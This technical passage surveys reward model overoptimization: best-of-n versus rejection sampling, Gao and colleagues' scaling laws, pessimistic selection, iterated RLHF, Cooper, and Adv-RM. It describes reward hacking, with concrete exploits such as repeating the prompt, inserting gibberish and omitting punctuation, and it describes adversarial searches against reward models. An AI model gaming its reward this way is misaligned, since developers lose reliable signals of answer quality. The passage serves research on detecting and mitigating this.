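The formula gives 1.84 for $n = 16$ and 3.62 for $n = 100$. It is exact only when rewards vary continuously, so that no single answer has a noticeable probability, though many papers on RLHF treat it as always exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound for a language model, which has a finite set of possible answers.

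The bound is tight when the $n$ draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the bound exceeds the true divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is about 0.02 for $n = 100$ and $\delta$ of one in a million. For short answers, the bound can be far too high. If a model has only two possible answers, each with probability 1/2, the true divergence is at most $\log 2$, or about 0.69, for any $n$.

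The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy. Best-of-100 has the same divergence whether it selects the best answers or the worst exploits, so a small divergence isn't evidence that the selected answers are good.

### The same exploits under both methods

In the earlier example, 1% of the generator's outputs are exploits. If the critic mistakenly gives them the same ratio as good outputs, 4.44, rejection sampling keeps every exploit. Because the filter keeps only 23.5% of all draws, exploits make up about 4.3% of the kept outputs. This share doesn't change with the number of draws, because the filter accepts or rejects each output independently.

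Now suppose a reward model ranks exploits first, good outputs second and ordinary outputs last. Best-of-n returns an exploit whenever at least one appears among the $n$ draws, which has probability $1 - 0.99^n$:

| n | Ordinary | Good | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 4 | 66% | 30% | 4% |
| 16 | 19% | 67% | 15% |
| 25 | 7% | 71% | 22% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | 37% | 63% |

The share of good outputs peaks at about $n = 25$ and then falls, while the average reward keeps rising. Experiments with trained reward models have found the same pattern. At $n = 4$, which uses about as many samples per output as rejection sampling in this example, best-of-n returns about as many exploits as rejection sampling, and their results diverge only as $n$ grows.

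The critic's errors in these two cases aren't quite the same, because only the ratio tied exploits with good outputs. If the reward model also tied them and the program broke ties at random, best-of-n would return exploits at most 10% of the time. But a tiny error would break the tie. Raising the exploits' score from 4.44 to 4.5 leaves their share at 4.3% under rejection sampling but raises it from 10% to 63% under best-of-100.

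Rejection sampling is instead vulnerable to large errors. If the critic gives exploits a ratio of $R$ and gets everything else right, exploits make up

$$\frac{0.01R}{1 + 0.01R}$$

of the kept outputs. This is 50% at $R = 100$ and 82% at $R = 444$, which is worse than best-of-100. An error of this size isn't far-fetched, because the ratio is the exponential of the discriminator's raw output. Scoring exploits just 3.1 points above good outputs is enough to make $R$ equal to 100.

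A fixed sampling budget limits the share of exploits among the kept outputs. With $R = 444$ and 4.44 draws per kept output, Verine and colleagues' filter keeps all the exploits, 96% of the good outputs and 14% of the ordinary ones, so exploits make up 4.4% of what it keeps, compared with 82% without the budget. Best-of-n is similarly limited because it can multiply an output's probability by at most $n$. Best-of-100 will almost never return an exploit with a probability of one in a million, though reinforcement learning could in principle make it common.

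### Matching a distribution and maximizing a score

Best-of-n sampling doesn't reproduce the data distribution even with a perfect discriminator. In the example, 40% of the data are good, but best-of-n would return a good output 78% of the time at $n = 16$ and almost always at $n = 100$.

Maximizing a density ratio can also favor images that are rare in the data. Liu and colleagues observed that the ratio becomes very large wherever the generator rarely produces something that the data contain, even if it is rare in the data too. If an odd camera angle occurs in one photograph in 10,000 and in one generated image in 10 million, its ratio is 1,000. Rejection sampling handles this correctly because the high ratio is offset by how rarely such images appear among the candidates. Best-of-n with the same score would favor the odd angle whenever it appeared.

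If the reward is accurate, best-of-n works well for people who want a better answer than the average one rather than samples that match the data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) computed the highest average reward possible at each KL divergence for a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimization fell well short of it.

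However, the limit concerns the learned reward, and a method that raises this reward efficiently will also exploit its errors efficiently. The same paper proves that the loss from using an imperfect reward can grow exponentially with the size of the reward's error and with $1/\beta$. Discriminator rejection sampling is similarly sensitive to errors, because its target is the optimal RLHF policy for the reward $\ell(x)$ at $\beta = 1$.

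Beirami and colleagues' results suggest keeping $n$ modest. They proved that best-of-n beats a single answer from the starting model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, as ranked by the reward model. This ceiling rises only from 94% to 99% between $n = 16$ and $n = 100$, while the exploits' share in the worked example rises from 15% to 63%.

### A negative result for text

Discriminators have been less useful for selecting text. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) compared text GANs with ordinary language models trained to predict the next word. Earlier studies had often measured only text quality, so a GAN could look better just by producing less varied text. Lowering an ordinary model's temperature also trades variety for quality, by making likely words even more likely.

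On artificial text from a known source, four published GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74 for quality, where lower is better. The ordinary model scored 9.40 at its normal temperature but 5.50 at 0.4. When Caccia and colleagues varied the temperature of all the models, the ordinary model produced better quality than the GANs trained by reinforcement learning at every level of diversity, on both artificial text and news articles. They tried 300 configurations of their own GAN and only 50 of the ordinary model.

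They also tried rejection sampling with a discriminator's score, and reported only that it "did not provide any additional insights". This is weak evidence that the method can't work for text, because they gave no numbers and the models were small by current standards.

Rejection sampling needs many more draws for long texts because small differences at each word multiply. If the ratio can reach 1.1 at each word, it can reach about 117 over 50 words and nearly 14,000 over 100. The average number of draws per kept text grows just as fast.

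### Rejection and pessimism with reward models

Rejection sampling can also sample exactly from the best RLHF policy without reinforcement learning. The developer samples answers from the starting model and keeps each with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, an answer with a reward of 0 has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being kept. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes strong alignment by this method as computationally infeasible.

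Soft best-of-n is an approximation that takes less computation. It draws $n$ answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the method's distance from the best RLHF policy shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Ordinary best-of-n has no such guarantee in general, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also notes. *ExpBoN* (2026) introduces a variant that uses a different kind of noise for the random choice.

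Soft selection still follows the reward model's errors, so the developer has to decide how much to trust the scores. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compared this problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They proved that as $n$ increases in best-of-n, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the point where it changes, but needs a set of answers with known true rewards.

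Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, changed the selection rule so that more draws can't cause unlimited harm. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, uses rejection sampling to approximate

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\left(0,\, \frac{r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the best policy under a chi-squared penalty, which is based on the squared ratio between the policy's and the starting model's probabilities and so punishes large increases severely. An answer's weight now grows in a straight line with its reward instead of exponentially.

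Give the exploits in the worked example a reward of 1, good outputs 0.9 and ordinary outputs 0, with $\beta = 0.1$:

| Selection rule | Ordinary | Good | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | Under 0.01% | 37% | 63% |
| Best policy with a KL penalty | 0.1% | 77% | 23% |
| Best policy with a chi-squared penalty | 8% | 82% | 10% |

The number of draws needed also falls, from as many as $e^{1/\beta}$ to roughly $1/\beta$. Huang, Block and colleagues proved that the method's worst-case guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of draws increases. They also found cases in which the loss from best-of-n grows with the square root of $n$.

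They then compared the methods on grade-school math problems with 8,192 draws, using Phi-3-Mini as the language model. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest reward models, both methods improved accuracy by 12% to 13%, with best-of-n slightly ahead. The comparison used the best value of $\beta$ for each task, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. Pessimism therefore seems most useful as protection against a poor reward model.

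Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, considered that method too conservative because it penalizes unusual answers whether or not the reward model is likely to score them wrongly. They instead trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then lowered the reward of unfamiliar answers by subtracting a multiple of the network's prediction error. With 512 draws, accuracy on the same kind of math problems was 71.5% with the reward alone and 81.1% with the correction.

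On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks that the small network had not trained on, the correction raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%. But ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer gave 22.1%. Using the reward model evidently lowered accuracy on these tasks, and the correction recovered only part of the loss.

Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of error, since an exploit can look ordinary. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied robots that sample several possible movements and use a simulator to choose among them. They compared an accurate simulator with one that contained deliberate errors. Across 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidate movements from 1 to 75 reduced the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5% with the accurate simulator, but only to 9.1% with the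 flawed one.

Soft selection helped modestly. When the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, soft selection raised the rate of safe task completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. When the predicted positions of objects contained errors, the rate rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. No single setting worked best for every kind of error.

Khattar and colleagues also tried discarding every movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe, then choosing the best of the rest. When the predicted positions contained errors, the number of unsafe movements chosen this way rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The simulator had predicted that all of these movements were safe, so no filter based only on its predictions could have removed them.

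## Language models optimized against a frozen reward model

In the worked example of best-of-n sampling, the share of good answers peaked and then fell while the average reward kept rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They optimized against frozen reward models, using both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

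### A large reward model in place of people

To find where quality peaks, researchers have to measure it at many points in many runs, and the differences between neighboring points are small. Paying people to judge that many answers would have cost too much. Gao and colleagues used a reward model instead. They took InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, and treated its score as the truth, calling it the gold reward. The experiment had four steps:

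1. A GPT-3 model that had learned to imitate InstructGPT's sample answers wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the answer it scored higher.
3. The researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for validation. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They froze each proxy, optimized the language model against it with best-of-n or PPO, and recorded both scores.

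They shifted the scores so that the starting model averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score (0.90) but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

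The gold model makes mistakes too, and the experiment can't detect answers that fool both the gold model and the proxy. The two models probably share some errors, since all these reward models were GPT-3 models.

### The two fitted curves

Single questions are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting model, and fitted

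$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it bends down. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.

Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n the derivative is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, and for reinforcement learning it is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$. Solving for $d$ and substituting back gives:

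| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance $d$ at which the gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

(The caption of one chart in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but that is the peak's location.)

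With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 1 when $d = 2$. This is a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 147 draws by the formula given earlier. At a KL divergence of 16, the gold score is back to its starting value. With $\alpha = 0.45$ and $\beta = 0.15$, the gold score for reinforcement learning peaks at about 1.11 when $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$, a KL divergence of about 55, and returns to its starting value at a KL divergence of about 403. I chose these coefficients for illustration, but the resulting curves match the paper's findings that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n and peaked at a higher gold score.

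Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from runs with up to 1,000 draws, and the curve then predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right at the start of training.

KL divergence includes changes in the policy that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score, so the gap in KL between reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling doesn't show that reinforcement learning overoptimizes the reward model less. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

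### Larger proxies, more comparisons and larger policies

Larger proxies withstood more optimization. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same at every proxy size, and only $\beta$ fell as proxies grew. The formula for the peak has $\beta$ in an exponent, so small changes in $\beta$ shift the peak substantially. In the example above, lowering $\beta$ by a quarter, to 0.1125, moves the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to 403 and doubles its height to 2.26.

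More comparisons also helped, but proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes through the same comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

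Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and neither policy could deliberately manipulate its reward model. They warned that the curves might not hold for policies that can.

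### The KL penalty as early stopping

Most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at any given KL divergence, but not a higher gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle at some point on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, much as stopping the run early would have. They cautioned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

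This is compatible with the large benefits of a KL penalty that Ackermann and colleagues measured. A run without a penalty can go far past its peak, so a penalty that stops it sooner will look very good in comparison. Gao and colleagues instead tested whether stopping the unpenalized run at the right moment would do as well.

### Later tests of the curves

Overoptimization also occurs in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize posts, using DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with reference summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. With a loose KL constraint, most runs performed best after a quarter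 of one pass through the data.

The 2022 reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted them about equally well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the logarithmic term in the reinforcement-learning curve.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence the policy may use, the achievable gain grows roughly as

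$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The derivation treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ draws averages about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, and selecting it uses a KL divergence of about $\log n$, so a policy with KL divergence $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data also limit the gain, because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ different answers and carry no information about any others. The policy can at best pick the highest-reward answer among those, gaining about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$. Only some of the compared answers suit any given prompt, which lowers this second limit.

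For the experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For every proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any $n$. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, these formulas explained the following shares of the variation in peak gain:

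| Peak gain grows in a straight line with | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The first two are too close to separate here, and with noisy labels $\log M$ did slightly better for this proxy. With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. Across all settings, the $R^2$ for $\sqrt{\log M}$ was 0.97 to 0.99 without label noise and about 0.95 to 0.96 with it.

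Either way, the returns from adding comparisons diminish fast. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 1.02, and raising it by the same amount again would take a total of 1.2 billion. The rule also suggests that the KL budget should grow with $\log M$, so under best-of-n, twice as many comparisons justify about twice as many draws.

The 2022 curves follow one proxy as optimization continues, while the 2026 rule gives the height of the peak as the data grow. The rule's formula levels off once $K$ passes $\log M$ and doesn't describe the decline that follows. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train any policies. They used best-of-n and also reweighted the 8,192 sampled answers exponentially, as an ideal KL-penalized policy would. This reweighting can't reach a KL divergence above $\log 8192$, about 9, so the rule is untested at the higher divergences where reinforcement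 learning often operates.

### Why the highest scores contain the largest errors

A reward model can be right on average and still mislead a policy that selects by its scores. Suppose the quality of the starting model's answers varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy adds an independent error with the same mean and spread. A random answer has an average error of zero. But the best of 100 by proxy score averages about 3.55, and half of that is error, because an answer can reach the top by being good or by being overrated. For bell curves in general, an answer with proxy score $s$ has an expected quality of

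$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

where $X$ is quality and $Z$ is the error. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

It explains why gold scores rise more slowly than proxy scores. It doesn't explain why they fall, since the formula always increases with $s$.

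One possible cause of overoptimization is that extreme errors in the reward model are common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if errors are independent of quality and extreme errors are rare enough, weakening the KL penalty keeps raising true quality, provided quality has no ceiling. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that huge errors aren't very rare, a policy can get an enormous reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. For example, making a one-in-a-million answer appear 1% of the time requires a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If the reward model overrates that answer by 1,000 points, the average reward rises by 10 while nearly all the other answers stay the same.

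Existing reward models don't seem to be that bad. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open models and found mostly bell-shaped distributions. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would score highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of more than 13.

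The more likely cause is that the proxies' errors depend on the kind of answer. The proxies were trained on comparisons of the starting model's answers, which provide little information about the kinds of answers that model rarely writes. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They attribute most of the decline, and so most of $\beta$, to such failures.

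*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how training can fail even when the proxy reward has a low average error. In the example, 99% of the starting model's answers are good, with a true reward of 0, and 1% are bad, with a true reward of −1. The proxy scores the good answers correctly but gives the bad ones +1, so its mean squared error on the starting model's answers is only $0.01 \times 2^2 = 0.04$. But the policy that maximizes the proxy reward with a KL penalty of weight 0.1 multiplies the odds of a bad answer by $e^{10}$, which makes 99.6% of its answers bad.

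More labels on typical answers would do little to prevent this, because 99 out of 100 labels would go to answers the proxy already scores correctly. Checking whether reward correlates with quality can also fail. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers in which reward and quality are positively correlated under the starting model, yet the worst and rarest answer has the highest reward.

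### A GAN whose discriminator stops updating

Goodfellow and colleagues had warned about the equivalent problem in their original GAN paper. They wrote that if the generator trains too long without an update to the discriminator, it turns too many different random inputs into the same image. They called this "the Helvetica scenario".

Without a KL penalty, the best policy in the gold-reward experiment would similarly collapse to one answer per prompt. The gold scores couldn't have revealed such a collapse, because a policy that gives the same good answer every time it sees a prompt has a high average score.

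BigGAN's generator, already close to collapse, failed as soon as Brock and colleagues froze its discriminator, whereas the language models improved for a while before they got worse. The difference probably comes partly from what each critic had learned. Late in training, a discriminator separates real images from generated ones that are nearly as good, so its scores reflect whatever small differences remain at that moment. A reward model learns from answers that differ widely in quality, so a policy can improve by raising its score before the reward model's errors dominate. The Dirac-GAN with a frozen discriminator behaves more like the language models, since its generator reaches the data before moving past it.

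### Frozen reward models in current practice

Developers now train language models against several kinds of reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes human feedback, feedback from AI judges, and verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks a math answer or runs tests on code.

A verifiable reward takes little compute, is consistent, and gives the model no learned critic to exploit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making a task verifiable whenever possible. It adds that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way, and that learned reward models are still useful there. Checkers also have gaps. Wang and colleagues note that a program checking only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with made-up reasoning.

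For open-ended tasks, many developers have turned to rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a method in which a rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, a language model judges an answer against each one, and a formula combines the judgments into a reward. The judge is a frozen critic if its weights and instructions stay fixed. Unlike Gao and colleagues' proxies, it didn't learn from the starting model's answers, but training a policy to maximize its scores will still select for its errors.

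Researchers study these judges with an updated form of the gold-reward experiment. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy against one judge, then rescores its answers with a panel of three stronger models from different companies. A criterion counts as met only if all three agree. Both scores use the same prompts and rubrics, so a gap between them suggests a fault in the training judge. Using models from different companies reduces the risk of shared errors but doesn't remove it.

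DeepSeek has moved further from the 2022 setup. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes using simple rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the policy itself grades answers against rubrics, replacing conventional reward models that output a single number. Reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its writing. DeepSeek reports that this method needs only a small set of human annotations and gives highly robust scores.

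DeepSeek used this process to train specialist models, then trained the final model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of them on answers that the final model generated. This last stage doesn't maximize a reward, but the final model could still copy exploits that the specialists had learned.

DeepSeek's method shows that a leading open-weight model can be trained without a separate, frozen reward model, though it doesn't establish what other laboratories do. DeepSeek's judge changes during training, as a GAN discriminator does. Unlike a discriminator, which is trained to catch the generator's mistakes, the judge shares its weights with the model it grades. An error the model has learned could therefore produce both a wrong answer and a high score for that answer.

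## Correcting the reward model on the policy's own outputs

A frozen reward model fails partly because it never trained on the kinds of answers the policy later learns to write. Retraining it on those answers should help, but they first have to be labeled as good or bad. A GAN's discriminator doesn't need this step because each image is already known to be real or generated. For language models, researchers have tried getting the label from a trusted judge, a rule, a disagreement between two reward models, and a detector trained to recognize exploits.

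### Labels from a trusted judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied what happens when developers repeat the whole RLHF cycle several times. As in the 2022 scaling laws, a large reward model took the place of human labelers. This gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million. Each round had three steps:

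1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model picked the better one.
2. The researchers trained a new proxy on the comparisons, always starting from the same base model.
3. They froze the proxy and trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps, with a very weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.0001$).

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold scores of policies that restarted from the original model stayed above zero even at high divergences. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank with each round, but the gains were small after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

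The reward models did best when they trained on the comparisons from every round so far, 4,000 by the end. Part of that advantage comes from having more data. But a proxy trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first round's proxy, which trained on the same number. Performance therefore depends on which answers the labels cover as well as how many labels there are.

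Old comparisons probably help because they correct the opposite error from the new ones. If the first round's comparisons favor longer answers and the policy then writes far too much, the second round's will favor shorter ones. As the Dirac-GAN illustrated, a critic needs examples from both sides to learn that the best length lies in between.

Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models instead of the old data. They combined the models by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights. With the smaller reward models, none of these methods did better than using the newest model alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the results from combining all the data.

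Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized in the first two rounds, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted, with data combined in the same way, improved every round.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of randomness in the policy's answers after so much training. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy still produces, so correcting the reward model helps little once the policy has almost stopped producing good ones. As a compromise, starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final weights led to steady improvement, but it couldn't recover the runs that had overoptimized most. Restarting also has drawbacks, since it discards the policy's earlier progress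 and limits how far training can go.

Repeated rounds are not guaranteed to converge. The paper borrows the idea of a *performatively stable* model, which here means a reward model that would not change if developers retrained it on the answers of a policy optimized against it. Retraining is known to converge to such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model changes the policy's answers only a little. RLHF can violate this condition badly. At $\beta = 0.0001$, a reward difference of 0.001 makes the ideal policy favor one of two initially equally likely answers by about 22,000 to 1, and a correction of 0.002 would reverse those odds. Real training stops far short of the ideal policy, which may be why the experiments were less unstable than this example suggests.

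Retraining the reward model on a trusted judge's labels can't correct the judge's own errors, because its scores are treated as the truth here, as they were in the 2022 experiment. The judge also labels only a sample of answers, so rare answers with very high scores can go uncorrected. Wolf and colleagues found signs of this when they compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores instead of the averages. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergences.

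### Labels from rules

When a task has a known correct answer, a program can supply labels fast enough to update the reward model at every step. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this for math problems. Its reward model takes the problem, a reference answer and the policy's solution, and estimates the probability that the solution is correct.

The rule is a program called Math-Verify, which extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the reference. Of the 360 solutions it accepted in a test, 345 were correct, or 96%. But it accepted only 63% of the correct solutions, because it often failed to find an answer written in an unusual format. Hong and colleagues therefore relied on the rule more when it accepted a solution than when it didn't.

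At each training step, the policy generates 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model's scores determine the policy's update. The program then picks one solution that the rule accepts. A separate language model rewrites that solution to end in a wrong answer, and the program checks that the rule rejects the new version. The reward model trains on the original and rewritten solutions as a pair, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

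The researchers compared this method with two others, one that used the rule itself as the reward and one that kept the same reward model frozen. These are the average accuracies on five sets of math problems:

| Reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Rule | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
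| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The paper prints 38.91% for the frozen reward model with Qwen, but the five scores beside it average 29.2%.)

With the reward model frozen, the policy's reward jumped to nearly 1 at around step 120, while the policy's accuracy on test problems collapsed. When the reward model was updated during training, the reward stayed near 0.5 and the policy's accuracy kept improving. The reward model's accuracy stayed at about 89.7% throughout, so the updates didn't destabilize it.

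The effect is large, but the correction differs somewhat from the one a discriminator receives, because in Cooper the policy supplies only the good examples, and the bad ones are deliberate rewrites of those. If the policy finds an exploit, the reward model never trains on it as a wrong answer and has to generalize from ordinary mistakes. The comparison between frozen and updated reward models also doesn't show whether continual updating was essential, since training on the same kind of pairs beforehand might have removed some of the weaknesses.

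The method also can't correct the reward model on the problems where the policy does worst. If the rule accepts none of the 16 solutions to a problem, there is no good example to build a pair from, so training skips that problem. A policy that had switched completely to an exploit would therefore stop generating the data needed to correct it.

The reward model also inherits the rule's errors. It is trained on few correct solutions in formats that Math-Verify can't read, and the rule would label a rewrite wrong if it were still correct but hard to parse. The rule also accepts a correct final answer reached by bad reasoning. Where the rule works, using it directly as the reward came within about half a percentage point of Cooper's accuracy, so the extra reward model is justified only if it helps on answers that rules can't read.

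### Labels from disagreement between reward models

Two reward models with different errors can expose each other's mistakes. If one gives an answer a high score and the other gives it a very low one, at least one of them is wrong. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to search for such answers, using a method they call Adv-RM. If $R_1$ is the reward model under attack and $R_2$ is the second one, the search maximizes

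$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives the starting model's answers to the prompt, and $C$ is set so that answers below the threshold always do worse. The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12. It needs to be large because at $\lambda = 1$, an answer with scores of 5 and 2 gets the same reward, 3, as one with scores of 1 and −2, even though both reward models rate the first answer highly and differ only in how highly. At $\lambda = 10$, the first gets −15 and the second gets 21. In a test with a gold reward model, setting $\lambda$ to 1 lowered the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%.

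The attack worked on three leading public reward models. For each one, human judges compared about 50 of the answers it found with ordinary answers that the reward model had scored lower. They judged the attack's answer worse in 100% of cases for a reward model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for one with 70 billion and 79% for one with 340 billion. Overtraining a policy against the same reward models succeeded only 18% to 24% of the time. One reward model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

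A language model would have been a less reliable judge of some of these answers. For the reward model with 70 billion parameters, Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks that it checked, compared with 83% for people. (It had to prefer the ordinary answer in both orders of presentation, which made the test stricter.)

To correct a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues labeled each successful attack as worse than an above-average answer from the starting model. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the corrected reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF, but their peak quality was only slightly higher. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many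 as ordinary RLHF.

Disagreement between the reward models can label answers without human input, but the label depends on the second reward model being right. The size of the disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score among the starting model's ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attack's answers, where disagreement was much larger. The researchers therefore kept only answers with unusually large disagreement.

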